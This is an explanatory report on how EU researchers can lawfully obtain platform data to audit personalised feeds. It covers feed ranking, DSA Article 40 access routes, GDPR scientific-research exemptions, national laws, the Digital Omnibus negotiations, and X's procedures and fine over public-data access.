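# Researcher access to platform data for auditing personalisation: legal routes and scientific-research exemptions

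## What an audit of personalisation needs to see, and who holds it

Personalisation is the selecting or ordering of content for a user on the basis of data about that user. Social networks, video services, shops and search engines all do it, which is why two people who open the same app at the same moment usually see different things. An audit is an outside, systematic test of what such a system does and with what effects: whether a feed gives one political party more reach than another, say, or shows job adverts to men more often than to women. (The EU's Digital Services Act, or DSA, also makes the largest platforms commission checks of their own compliance. Those are compliance audits, a separate matter.)

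Outside auditors are at a disadvantage because the platform decides what to show and shares little of its record of what it showed. Researchers in the EU can now get parts of that record through several legal routes, but what they can prove varies greatly from one part to another. Following a post on its way into a feed helps explain why.

### How a post gets into a feed

A platform with billions of posts cannot score every post for every user in the time an app takes to load, so it first makes a rough selection, a step called candidate generation. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, says this step usually leaves a few hundred posts. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the recommendation code that X, formerly Twitter, published in 2025 and found more, about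 1,700 candidates per request. Some came from accounts the user follows, and the rest from accounts that X's models had matched to the user's interests.

A machine-learning model then estimates how likely the user is to like, reply to, share or otherwise engage with each candidate post. It bases this estimate on how similar users reacted to similar posts. Platforms judge similarity by whom people follow, by age, language and location, and above all by past behaviour, because they have so much data on it. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, with videos averaging 20 seconds and half of them skipped, leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million videos.

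Ranking turns these estimates into an order. In the documentation for its current feed code, X (2026) gives the rule as a weighted sum over 15 possible actions:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

Each p is the predicted probability that the user will take a particular action on the post, and each w is the weight the company gives that action. A predicted like or repost raises the score, while a predicted block, mute or report lowers it. X then makes some corrections, for instance lowering the scores of repeated posts by the same author so that one account does not fill the screen.

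The platform then displays the top of the list, mixed with advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow. Position matters because few people scroll to the end. Narayanan cites Instagram's own figure that users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds in 2016. The platform logs what it showed and how the user responded, and uses the log to make its next predictions. X reports that it has removed every hand-built feature from its system, leaving a model that works from the user's logged history of likes, replies and shares.

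All these steps are complicated by platforms' constant A/B tests, in which one group of users gets a changed version while another keeps the old one. Bekavac and Mayer describe how ranking settings in X's 2025 code can differ between such groups. On a given day, there may therefore be several versions of the algorithm to audit.

### What public posts leave open

In an invented case, Ana and Ben are both 19, live in the same town and follow the same fifty accounts, including one run by a local engineering firm. The firm posts an advert for an apprenticeship. Ben likes the post and Ana does not.

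At least two explanations fit these facts. The platform may have put the advert third in both feeds, and Ana scrolled past it. Or it may have put the advert third in Ben's feed and 140th in Ana's, and she closed the app after twenty posts. In both cases, the public record contains the same text, author, time and likes, including Ben's. A researcher with a copy of everything ever posted on the platform would still not know whether it treated Ana and Ben differently.

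Exposure data, which record what the platform showed each user, when and in what position, would settle that much. If they confirm that Ana's advert was in 140th place, they still don't show why. The ranking scores partly explain it. Suppose the model gave Ben a 10% chance of liking the advert and a 1% chance of replying, against 2% and 0.1% for Ana. If a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10, the advert scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 for Ben and 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03 for Ana. These scores account for the advert's position, but they don't explain why the predictions for Ana were low.

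Ana may have skipped a dozen posts about engineering that month, or the model may have inferred from her viewing history that she is a woman, and women on this platform seldom like such adverts. The second could happen without anyone intending it. Narayanan explains that a model can reconstruct age, gender or race as a by-product of finding patterns in behaviour, and gives the example of Black Netflix users who complained that the service had chosen their film thumbnails by race. Netflix replied, truthfully, that it does not ask for anyone's race, but that did not rule the effect out. To tell the two explanations apart, an auditor needs the attributes and inferences that the platform holds about its users. Ana may also have been in a test group with different weights that week, which only the platform's records of its experiments would show.

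So an audit may need five kinds of data: public posts, exposure data, user attributes and inferences, ranking scores, and records of experiments. It also needs far more than two users, since any two can differ by chance. Many audits need only some of these data. A study of whether women see fewer apprenticeship adverts than men needs only exposure data and each user's gender. A study of what causes the difference also needs the ranking scores.

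### Who can observe each kind

The platform holds all five, or at least is the only party in a position to. What others can observe falls away quickly.

Anyone who can load the page can see public posts, though not necessarily collect them in bulk. Users see their own exposure data on screen, in the right order, but seldom keep any of it. Researchers can see the same data for test accounts, which they create and operate to record what the platform shows. Users know the attributes they have declared and could in theory recall what they clicked, but they do not normally know what a platform has inferred about them. They cannot see ranking scores or experiments, and someone in a test group has no obvious way to notice.

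Platforms also have the advantage of knowing what data they hold, which researchers do not. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the main imbalances between the two sides. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports a similar point from a keynote by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, who told search-engine researchers that they have to imagine what form a platform's non-public data might take before they can request it. The best official guide is a recital in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which contains the detailed rules for researchers' access to non-public data. Its examples include individual histories of exposure and engagement, profile information, data used to personalise recommendations,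 and the results of A/B tests. These cover most of what Ana's case would need, though the list doesn't show that a given platform stores each item in usable form.

X has come closer than any other platform to making its system auditable by publishing code, but the release is incomplete. In a repository of roughly 615,000 lines, Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where running code depends on something X did not release, including the ranking models and the live values of 30 ranking weights. The public files set all of those weights to zero, so a reader can learn which actions the system predicts but not how it weights them. X published a rewritten version in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, and in May added a small pre-trained model, so outsiders can now run the process from end to end. The release still contains no exposure data, so it cannot show what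 any actual user was shown.

Missing records of experiments and temporary changes can also mislead researchers who have plenty of other data. Pierri and colleagues describe research that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, carried out with about two dozen prominent academics around the 2020 US election. A later independent analysis found that this research made Meta's platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally are, because it did not disclose temporary changes to the algorithm during the study.

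### The end of voluntary access

For years researchers relied on what platforms chose to offer, and Twitter was the most generous. Its free academic API, which let programs request data directly, supplied about 10 million tweets a month, according to Sheila Dang, who reported on its closure for Reuters in November 2023. Elon Musk bought the company in late 2022, and in February 2023 it told researchers that free access would end. Paid tiers costing between $100 and $42,000 a month replaced it. Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) noted that the $100 tier provided 10,000 tweets a month, about a thousandth of the free allowance.

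The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, an association of researchers and journalists, surveyed 167 people in the field that September. They reported 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to other platforms. The coalition had emailed its questions to its own members and to academic lists, so these figures count reported cases and are not an estimate for the whole field. Botometer, an Indiana University tool for detecting automated accounts that Musk had cited, was among the losses.

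Meta followed a year later. It had owned CrowdTangle, a free tool for tracking public posts on its platforms, since 2016, and closed it on 14 August 2024 (Meta, *CrowdTangle*, 2024). Dozens of organisations had asked Meta to keep the tool running until at least January 2025, after the US presidential election. Ortutay (2024) reported in *Meta axes misinformation monitor CrowdTangle despite watchdog warnings ahead of U.S. election* that Meta limited the replacement, the Meta Content Library, to academics and nonprofits, which shut out most newsrooms.

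Both tools gave access to public posts. They were excellent for tracking who said what and how far it spread, but neither would have helped with Ana and Ben. The closures showed that a company could withdraw even this limited access whenever it liked, and that researchers had no right to object.

### The legal vocabulary

The DSA changed that position for the largest services. Article 40 gives researchers rights of access to data, but only from very large platforms. These are online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and that the European Commission has designated. Smaller platforms are not covered, even though they may personalise just as heavily.

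On 31 August 2026 the European Commission announced three additions to the list in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. They brought the total to 28, according to Xinhua's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under additional regulatory requirements* (2026). Rijo's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that Reddit declared 57.2 million users and Roblox 46.6 million, just over the threshold for designation. The Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine because it answers queries and can search the web to do so. All three have until January 2027 to meet the extra obligations.

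Research under Article 40 must also concern a systemic risk, which means one of the categories of societal harm in Article 34. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list four: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to elections, civic discourse and public security; and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors or physical and mental well-being. Personalisation as such is not on the list. Research on the apprenticeship advert would qualify, because non-discrimination is a fundamental right. A project on whether music feeds have become repetitive would be harder to fit into one of these categories.

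Each member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, the national body that supervises the DSA and vets researchers who want non-public data. The Commission enforces the DSA against very large platforms and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

The remaining terms come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to researchers and to platforms of any size. Personal data are any information about an identified or identifiable person. Ana's exposure data are personal data, and they remain so after her name is deleted if someone could still link the records to her. Public posts usually count too, because their authors can be identified.

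Whoever decides why and how to process personal data is the controller and is legally responsible for the processing. The platform is the controller of its own logs, and a university that obtains a copy for its own study normally becomes the controller of that copy. Each needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 GDPR, but they can rely on different ones. When a platform hands over data that a Digital Services Coordinator has demanded, its basis is a legal obligation. The researchers who receive the data need a different basis, such as a task in the public interest.

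Stricter rules protect special categories of data, which reveal such things as health, political opinion, religion or sexual orientation. Audits of personalisation soon encounter such data, because a list of what someone has read or watched can reveal a good deal about their politics or health. Platforms may already have inferred this information. X's 2025 code includes a label for the political leaning of each post, and a logging function, off by default, that counts how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts each viewer received. Bekavac and Mayer found no sign that the label affects ranking, but they think inferring the leaning of identifiable users' posts comes close to processing special categories of data.

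### Which route reaches which data

Article 40 DSA gives researchers two routes, one to public data and one, after vetting, to non-public data. Researchers can also work with users who obtain their own data under the GDPR and donate it, or collect data without the platform's help, by scraping (copying web pages automatically) or using test accounts. The table shows which of the five kinds of data each route could reach in principle. Platforms have often handed over less.

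| Route | Data within reach | Data out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Public-data right, Article 40(12) DSA | Public posts and their visible counts of likes, shares and views | Exposure data, inferences, ranking scores, experiments |
| Vetted access, Article 40(4) DSA | Potentially all five kinds, for one approved project on a systemic risk | Whatever the platform does not hold |
| Users' access and portability rights, with data donation | Participants' own exposure data, attributes and some inferences, so far as the platform's copy includes them | Data on everyone else; ranking weights and experiments |
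| Scraping | Posts and counts visible on the platform's pages | What individual users saw |
| Test accounts | Exposure data for accounts that researchers control | What real users saw; ranking scores and experiments |

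## How data protection law treats scientific research

Whichever route researchers take to a platform's data, they have to comply with the GDPR. The regulation relaxes particular rules for research across half a dozen articles, but it has no general research exemption. Researchers may reuse data that someone else gathered for another purpose, because the law presumes that research is compatible with the original purpose. They may keep data for longer than others can, and they may process special categories of data where a law on research permits it. In some situations, they may refuse requests to delete data or objections to the study.

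All of these relaxations depend on Article 89(1), which requires appropriate safeguards for the people whose data is processed for research. A team that leaves a spreadsheet of named users on a shared drive cannot count on any of the relaxations, even if its work is plainly scientific.

*Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) is the fullest official account of how the rules fit together. It is a draft from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of EU data protection authorities that issues guidelines on the GDPR. The board adopted it on 15 April 2026 for public consultation, which closed on 25 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on guidelines* (2026). No final version seems to have appeared by early December. A university's lawyers are likely to follow even the draft because,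 although guidelines are not law, these come from the authorities that enforce it.

### What counts as research

The GDPR's articles do not define scientific research. Under recital 159, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, the term has a broad meaning that takes in applied research, technological development and privately funded work. The EDPB adds that nobody may stretch it beyond its common meaning, and gives six factors for deciding:

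1. The researchers work methodically, in the way their field expects, usually with a research plan and a hypothesis. Exploratory work needs only a stated objective.
2. They follow the ethical standards of the field.
3. They aim at verifiable results, open their methods, data and conclusions to criticism, normally through peer review, and share what they find. Trade secrets and intellectual property can limit the sharing.
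4. They are independent. The team chooses its own questions and methods and is free to publish, and its members have academic qualifications or proven experience, or work under someone who has.
5. They aim to add to society's general knowledge and wellbeing, though they may have a commercial aim as well.
6. The work could add to existing scientific knowledge or apply it in a new way.

A project is presumed to be research if it meets all six criteria. If it misses one or two, it can still qualify, but the controller has to justify why and be able to prove it.

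Suppose a university team wants to know whether a platform shows adverts like Ana's apprenticeship advert to women less often than to men. The team writes a protocol, gets approval from the university's ethics board, analyses exposure data for a large sample and submits a paper to a journal. This study fairly clearly meets all six factors. The platform may require the team to keep some technical details confidential, which the third factor allows as long as others can still criticise the method and the result.

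An NGO running the same study with the same data could have more to explain. It may have no ethics board. Its engineers may lack doctorates, which is acceptable if they can show a record in the field. It may also have campaigned against the platform for years. The EDPB's fourth factor includes independence from the researchers' own prejudices, and a team has to be open about values that may influence its work. This doesn't bar campaigning organisations, but a report that states its hypothesis in advance and publishes its code will be far easier to defend as research than one that presents a few striking screenshots. An NGO can also fill these gaps easily by working with a university. In one of the EDPB's examples, a start-up studying bias in generative AI works with a university faculty, uses its ethics board and publishes a peer-reviewed paper with it, and the EDPB accepts the whole project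 as research.

The platform's internal test is the hardest of the three to classify as scientific research. An A/B test is a randomised experiment, often on more people than academic studies include, so its method is sound. But if the company runs it to find out which ranking keeps people scrolling, keeps the result to itself and decides what its staff may publish, the test fails on aim, verifiability and independence. The closest example in the guidelines is a retailer whose marketing staff analyse customers' purchases to plan campaigns, which the EDPB does not regard as research. Companies can qualify, though, and in another example the EDPB accepts a drug company's clinical trial. A study like Meta's 2020 election project, with outside academics and published results, would come much closer to qualifying than a routine product test.

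A platform whose experiments fail the test can still run them lawfully if it has another legal basis, but it cannot use the research relaxations.

### The safeguards

Researchers choose their safeguards after assessing the risks. The GDPR requires a formal data protection impact assessment if the risks are high, and always requires one for large-scale processing of special categories of data. The EDPB wants researchers to consider outcomes beyond privacy, such as discrimination, stigma or reputational damage, and the effects on family and friends.

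Researchers must next decide how identifiable the data need to be. They must use anonymous data if these would answer the question. If not, they should use pseudonymised data, which no longer contain direct identifiers but can still be linked to a person with additional information. They may work with names or account handles only where this is strictly necessary. A table of how many men and women saw the apprenticeship advert can be anonymous. A study that follows Ana's feed over six months needs pseudonymised data, because the researchers have to know that the June and December records belong to the same person.

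Pseudonyms protect people less than they appear to in this field. If a person's likes are visible on the platform and also included in the research file, anyone with the file could look for the matching record and see what else that person was shown. The EDPB warns that combining datasets raises this risk, and it expects researchers to keep checking that their pseudonymisation still works for as long as they hold the data.

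That is why it also lists measures beyond pseudonymisation, chosen according to the risk. They include an ethics or oversight board, a secure environment in which researchers analyse data without downloading them, contracts that forbid re-identification, confidentiality duties for staff, and care over what is published. An auditor holding millions of feeds would presumably need several of these measures, while an auditor holding a few thousand posts by politicians would need fewer.

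Safeguards also apply to storage. Researchers may keep data after a project ends so that others can check the results, or for later projects in a recognisable area of research. The EDPB does not accept keeping data for future research of an unspecified kind.

### A legal basis without consent

Researchers need a legal basis for processing personal data, even for scientific research. Consent is one such basis, and it suits studies of volunteers. Collecting it from two million users whose records a platform holds is impractical, so large audits mostly depend on two other bases.

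The first legal basis is a task in the public interest, under Article 6(1)(e). This basis needs support in EU or national law, but the law need not mention the particular study. A statute that gives an institution the job of doing research in a field is enough. The EDPB's examples include the Finnish Data Protection Act, the French Research Code and the Swedish law on higher education. A private body can also use this basis if a law covers its activities. Public universities often have little choice but to use it, because a public authority may not rely on legitimate interest when it processes data to perform its tasks.

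Legitimate interest, under Article 6(1)(f), is the usual alternative for NGOs and private institutes. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2024) explain how to use it, and the board adopted their final version on 10 November 2026, after a consultation that began two years earlier. They set three conditions, all of which the controller must meet, and which it should assess and document before it starts:

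- It, or a third party, pursues an interest that is lawful, clearly articulated and real at the time.
- It needs the personal data for that interest, and could not reasonably achieve the same thing just as effectively by less intrusive means.
- The interests, rights and freedoms of the people concerned do not override that interest.

Suppose the NGO bases its study of apprenticeship adverts on legitimate interest. The first condition is easy to meet, because finding out whether a platform discriminates is a lawful and specific aim. The EDPB accepts scientific research as a legitimate interest even when the researchers hope to earn money from it. The second condition is harder to meet, because the NGO may not use the records of real people if test accounts registered as men and women would answer the question just as well. It would have to explain why they wouldn't, for instance because new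 accounts lack the years of behaviour that the platform learns from.

Being scientific research helps most with the third condition. The EDPB says controllers can often give research significant weight in the balance because of its value to society. They must weigh this against the effect on users and what users could reasonably expect, which they can find out by consulting organisations that represent users. Safeguards help the controller's case only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires, so an impact assessment that an NGO had to carry out does not count. If users' interests still outweigh the research, the NGO can add safeguards and repeat the balancing test. If no safeguards are enough, it needs another legal basis.

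The November guidelines have a chapter on specific contexts, such as fraud prevention and direct marketing, but research is not one of them. The April draft therefore remains more useful for audits.

### Why feeds reveal politics and health

In addition to the requirement for a legal basis, Article 9 prohibits processing special categories of data unless one of its listed exceptions applies. The EDPB, following the EU's Court of Justice, interprets these categories broadly, to include both data from which someone could deduce a sensitive fact and the deductions themselves.

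A feed contains a lot of this sensitive data. Three weeks of posts about insulin pumps suggest that the user, or someone close to them, has diabetes. Many videos from one party's candidates suggest how the user votes, or at least how the platform predicts they vote. Some audits produce sensitive data even when they start from harmless records. To find out whether a platform favours one party, researchers have to label posts by political leaning and count how many of each kind each user received, which creates a political profile of every user in the sample.

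One exception covers data that people have manifestly made public themselves. The EDPB sets a high threshold for it, requiring that the user intended, by a clear and deliberate act, to make the information available to everyone. Researchers should therefore check in the platform's settings that posts become public only after the user has actively chosen this. A photo that a friend uploaded doesn't qualify, and publishing one fact about one's health or politics doesn't bring other facts of the same kind under the exception.

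The EDPB gives two examples in which the exception applies. In one, political scientists collect opinions that politicians have posted on public profiles. In the other, psychologists study young adults' wellbeing using profiles that are public only because the users chose to make them so. The psychologists also pseudonymise the data, inform the users through the platform and let them object.

In audits, the exception for data that people have manifestly made public covers roughly their public posts. A user may have said publicly that she votes Green without ever publishing a list of what the platform showed her, and most users couldn't publish one if they wanted to. An auditor working with exposure data therefore needs either the user's explicit consent or the scientific-research exception in Article 9(2)(j).

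Researchers can rely on Article 9(2)(j) only where an EU or national law allows the processing. That law must be proportionate and contain specific measures to protect people, and researchers must show that it covers their project and that they have taken those measures. They may need further safeguards if the project creates risks that the legislators did not foresee. Most of the data protection laws that the EDPB lists under this heading are national, so what an auditor may do with political data depends a good deal on where the auditor works.

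### What researchers may refuse

People whose data is in a dataset normally have the right to know about it, get a copy of their data, have mistakes corrected and data deleted, and object to its use. Four provisions relax these rights for research.

| Provision | What researchers may do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14(5)(b) | Not inform each person, where the data came from another source | Informing people is impossible, would take disproportionate effort, or would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it |
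| Article 17(3)(d) | Refuse to delete data | Deletion would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it |
| Article 21(6) | Refuse an objection | The processing is necessary for a task carried out for reasons of public interest |
| Article 89(2) | Limit the rights to access, correction, restriction (a freeze on use) and objection | An EU or national law allows it, the right would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it, and the limit is necessary |

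The exception for disproportionate effort matters most to large audits. The EDPB accepts that effort can be disproportionate if there are very many people to inform and their contact details are hard to find or out of date, or if the data are old, for instance more than ten years. But it interprets the exception narrowly, and researchers who can easily and lawfully get contact details cannot use it. An auditor with two million pseudonymised feeds has no addresses, but the platform can easily message all of those users. The EDPB regards it as good practice for the party that supplies the data to help with the notices, though it is unclear how much an unwilling platform would help. Even where the exception applies, researchers should publish information about the study, on a website or in the media.

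Telling users that researchers are watching their feeds can spoil a study, because they may start clicking on more respectable content. The EDPB allows covert research in such cases if it is strictly necessary and has extra safeguards such as ethical review. The researchers should still inform the public, or tell the individuals once doing so can no longer cause harm.

The exception does not apply to data that researchers collect directly from participants. In an EDPB example, a music faculty studies folk fans through an add-on for a music platform and has to inform them before the download starts. Data that researchers infer falls under the rules for indirect collection. If an auditor infers a user's gender from their profile, the EDPB treats the inference as new personal data, and the user has a right to know about it.

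Whether a research team can refuse a deletion request depends partly on how much the deletion would damage the study. Removing one person from a sample of 50,000 would do little damage, so the team must normally comply if that person has grounds for deletion. The team has a better case for refusing if the person is one of 40 participants whose feeds it has followed in detail for a year. Losing a participant in the middle of a long study also does more damage than losing one after it ends. If the team relied on a participant's consent and the participant withdraws it, the team must delete their data on request unless another legal basis justifies keeping the data.

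A controller that wants to continue processing a person's data after they object must normally show compelling grounds that override the person's interests, but for research it is enough that the processing is necessary for a public-interest task. The EDPB extends this rule to controllers that rely on legitimate interest, if their interest coincides with a public one, which would help an NGO investigating discrimination. The researchers must still consider the person's particular situation. For example, someone with a rare disease or a relative of one of the researchers may be recognisable even under a pseudonym.

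### Two countries, two sets of rules

The GDPR leaves much of the treatment of scientific research to national law. The EDPB's draft lists a number of national statutes by section but does not describe them, and the EDPB notes that it has not reviewed them. The German and Danish laws, both on the list, differ widely.

Section 27 of the German Federal Data Protection Act permits research on special categories of data without consent if the processing is necessary and the researchers' interest substantially outweighs that of the people concerned. The researchers weigh these interests themselves. They must anonymise the data as soon as the research allows. People keep their rights to access, correction, restriction and objection except to the extent that exercising them would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Researchers may also refuse access if providing it would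 take disproportionate effort.

The Danish Data Protection Act instead requires that the study be of significant importance to society and that research or statistics be the only purpose of the processing. When data are used solely for research or statistics, the same four rights do not apply at all, even if a particular request would do no harm.

If Ana were in a German sample and asked for a copy of her record, the team would have to consider whether providing it would damage the study or take too much effort. A Danish team could decline without considering either. Starting a study is arguably harder in Denmark, though, because a modest study of one platform's music recommendations might not be important enough to society. Sweden instead puts its exception in the law on ethical approval of research on human beings.

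In its response to the EDPB's consultation, CIPL (2026), an industry-backed privacy think tank, complained of "persistent fragmentation in national interpretation". Businesses have their own reasons for wanting uniform rules, but differing national interpretations are also a problem for academics who audit a platform in several countries.

### Academic expression

Article 85 GDPR offers academics separate and potentially much wider protection. It obliges member states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, including academic, journalistic, artistic and literary expression. Where necessary to do so, national law must provide exemptions from most of the regulation. These can cover its basic principles, the prohibition on processing special categories of data, all the rights in the table above, transfers abroad and even the powers of the supervisory authorities. The main chapter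 they cannot cover is the one on remedies and penalties.

The broad exemption in Article 85 would solve many of an auditor's problems, but its scope is unclear. The text does not specify whether academic expression covers only publishing and teaching, or also collecting the data beforehand. If it covered all research, the conditions in Article 89 would have little effect, which is a reason to read it more narrowly. For an audit, the exemption is most clearly useful when the report has to name people, such as politicians whose posts a platform boosted. Even apart from Article 85, the EDPB thinks publishing directly identifiable data can be appropriate in research on public figures.

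The EDPB's draft has no section on Article 85, so researchers have to rely on their own country's statute, which may treat academics less generously than the press. Newsrooms that test algorithms, and perhaps NGOs that publish similarly, may be better off using the exemption for journalism, a term to be interpreted broadly under the GDPR's recitals.

### The definition now under negotiation

In November 2025 the Commission proposed adding a definition of scientific research to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, quotes the proposed text, which would cover any research that "can also support innovation". The research would have to add to existing knowledge or apply it in new ways, aim at the growth of society's general knowledge and wellbeing, and follow the ethical standards of its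 field. It could also serve a commercial interest.

These conditions closely match three of the EDPB's six factors but omit the other three, which are a systematic method, verifiable results and independence. Without those three factors, the NGO would no longer have to explain its campaigning, and a platform could more easily present its internal tests as research. A test meant only to raise advertising revenue would still not qualify, because it lacks a wider aim.

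Qualifying as scientific research would bring more legal advantages under the package than it does today. According to a law firm's note published on Mondaq in December 2025, the package would confirm that research is a compatible purpose without a separate assessment, and add a limited exception to the duty to inform people. The firm also said that allowing commercial interests would greatly expand the scope of the exemptions. That seems overstated, because recital 159 already includes privately funded research and the EDPB accepts commercial aims.

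Member states' governments in the Council of the EU first seemed inclined to drop the definition. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights association EDRi, welcomed its apparent removal from an early compromise text. EDRi saw the definition as one of several threats to the core of the GDPR. But several delegations wanted a common definition, and a later note by the Council presidency brought one back in a "principle-based" form. Talks then stalled, and Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations* reported that the presidency's text disappeared from the agenda of the member states' ambassadors in the summer. Ireland took over the file when it assumed the presidency.

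The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The position also rejects the Commission's narrower definition of personal data. According to Rudl, the Commission had wanted to take pseudonymised data out of the GDPR. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council would keep the existing definition and add provisions on pseudonymisation. Under the Council's version, auditors could therefore not take a file of feeds outside the GDPR just by removing the names.

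In the European Parliament, two committees are jointly responsible for the proposal, and their lead negotiators disagree about how to define research. Aura Salla of the centre-right European People's Party and Marina Kaljurand of the Socialists and Democrats kept the Commission's definition largely unchanged in their joint draft report of June 2026. They have since tabled rival versions, which Wyber describes. Salla's follows the OECD's template for research and development, a category that includes companies' systematic work on new products. Kaljurand's drops the sentence on commercial interests and limits research to autonomous work in the public interest. The university's audit would qualify under either version. The platform's internal test might qualify under Salla's, but almost certainly not under Kaljurand's.

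Other members want no definition because they fear that one would become a way round data protection. Amendments conflict on whether developing and testing AI systems can be research. *Ranking*, by the privacy group noyb, analyses more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR and ePrivacy parts of the package. Wyber, who writes for an organisation that represents researchers, universities and libraries, prefers a clear definition to leaving each case to regulators and courts. He also expects other EU laws to use the definition, including a possible new copyright exception for research.

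Science Europe, an association of research funders and research organisations, takes a similar view in its *Position Statement Digital Omnibus* of 27 November 2026, but would change the test. It wants the law to define research by its activity and methods, regardless of any contribution to innovation. It welcomes the progress in the Council's position, but wants the definition to recognise basic, exploratory and reproducibility research as well. Reproducibility research is important for audits because platforms constantly change their systems, so a team may need to repeat last year's test exactly. A definition that required novelty could count against that work.

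According to Rudl, Parliament should settle its position in February 2027. It must do so before it can start negotiating a final text with the Council and the Commission. Until they agree on a text and it takes effect, auditors have recital 159 and the EDPB's six draft factors for guidance.

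## Access to publicly accessible data under Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act

Article 40(12) DSA gives researchers a right to access the public data of very large platforms, roughly the data that platforms used to supply voluntarily through Twitter's academic API and CrowdTangle. Platforms must provide the data "without undue delay", and in real time where technically possible. Researchers must meet four conditions and use the data only for research that contributes to detecting, identifying and understanding systemic risks in the EU.

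Researchers who want publicly accessible data apply directly to the platform. A national authority decides who qualifies for non-public data, but for public data the platform decides, even though applicants may later publish unwelcome findings about it. Most disputes over Article 40(12) have started with the platform's decision.

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) gives the most detailed official reading of the article. It fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA, one of which concerned researchers' access. The Republican-led Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives released a partly redacted copy in January 2026, before the Commission had published the decision. X is challenging the decision in court, so the Commission's reading may be overturned.

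### Who qualifies, and for what research

The four conditions come from Article 40(8), points (b) to (e):

- The researchers are independent from commercial interests.
- Their application discloses how the research is funded.
- They can keep the data secure and confidential and protect personal data, and they describe the measures they have taken to do so.
- They show that the data and the period they ask for are necessary and proportionate, and that the expected results will contribute to understanding systemic risks.

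Article 40(12) does not require researchers to belong to a research organisation or make their results public, as they must to get non-public data. The Commission concludes that unaffiliated people can qualify. Researchers outside the EU can also qualify, because the article limits what they study, not where they work. The Commission also accepts exploratory work, such as searching public posts to prepare a request for non-public data.

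The article expressly includes researchers at non-profit bodies, so an NGO studying apprenticeship adverts would have a good claim to access. Years of campaigning against the platform should not disqualify it, since the first condition concerns only commercial interests. The EDPB's draft test of independence is stricter, so the NGO could have a right to the data but still struggle to claim the GDPR's relaxations for research.

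X and the Commission disagree most about the word "solely". X took it to mean that every use of the data must directly and exclusively advance the understanding of systemic risks in the EU. The Commission holds that researchers must use the data only for research and not, for instance, to train a commercial AI model. It also requires that research to contribute to understanding systemic risks in the EU, but allows it to contribute to other things as well.

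Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, illustrate how X's reading differs from the Commission's with an American who collects posts about elections in several countries, some of them in the EU, to study influence operations. X would have objected that the researcher was outside the EU, that some of the posts had nothing to do with the EU, and that the project examined what people did on X rather than how X worked. The Commission would accept the project, because Article 34 covers risks from the use of a platform as well as from its design, and evidence from elsewhere can help explain what happens in Europe. Marsh and Seiling find it unclear whether everything a team later produces from the data must also contribute to research on risks in the EU.

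### What counts as public

The DSA does not define data that are "publicly accessible in their online interface". Recital 98 gives examples: aggregated interactions with content from public pages, public groups and public figures, including numbers of impressions, reactions, shares and comments. X argued that the word "aggregated" indicated summaries rather than detailed records. The Commission replied that the recital's items were only examples, and that the article requires only that the data be publicly accessible.

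On that reading, the right covers individual posts and the labels attached to them. X's API left out some of these labels, such as the warnings on sensitive posts and the marks on posts whose reach X has restricted. X admitted that the API did not match everything visible on the platform.

Other companies have also taken advantage of the lack of a definition of "publicly accessible". *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) reports that Meta has changed its definition of public data three times since it launched its research API, and that Meta's minimum follower count excludes many posts that Instagram recommends. Bekavac and Palmieri think the term should cover any content a platform recommends to users, together with all the metadata it sends to their devices.

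Even this broad definition would leave out what Ana and Ben each saw, and in what order. Platforms should also anonymise or pseudonymise personal data before sharing it, unless that would make the research impossible (Recital 98).

### From the form to the data

Each platform has its own application procedure. X's is the best documented because the European Commission obtained the company's internal guidelines and its records of individual applications.

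Suppose the NGO had applied to X in early 2024 for public posts advertising apprenticeships, with their numbers of likes and views. X's Google form would have asked for the NGO's name, the amounts and the direct and indirect sources of its funding, and evidence of its independence, which X suggested might include details of board members, shareholders and grant recipients. The NGO would also have had to explain why it needed the data, for how long, and how it would protect them. X did not send applicants a receipt or a copy of their answers, although Google Forms can do this automatically.

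Three X employees, all with other duties, reviewed the applications. The first email came after about a week and was usually a rejection. Applicants who passed this screening got further questions, often over several weeks, and had two weeks to answer each message. X repeatedly took more than a month to reply.

X gave approved researchers free access to the "Pro" tier of its API, which cost commercial customers $5,000 a month and supplied up to a million posts a month. Access lasted about six months, after which researchers had to ask for more time. X's developer agreement also barred them from sharing the data outside their organisation, unless the law required disclosure or the DSA's vetting procedure permitted the recipient, such as a Digital Services Coordinator.

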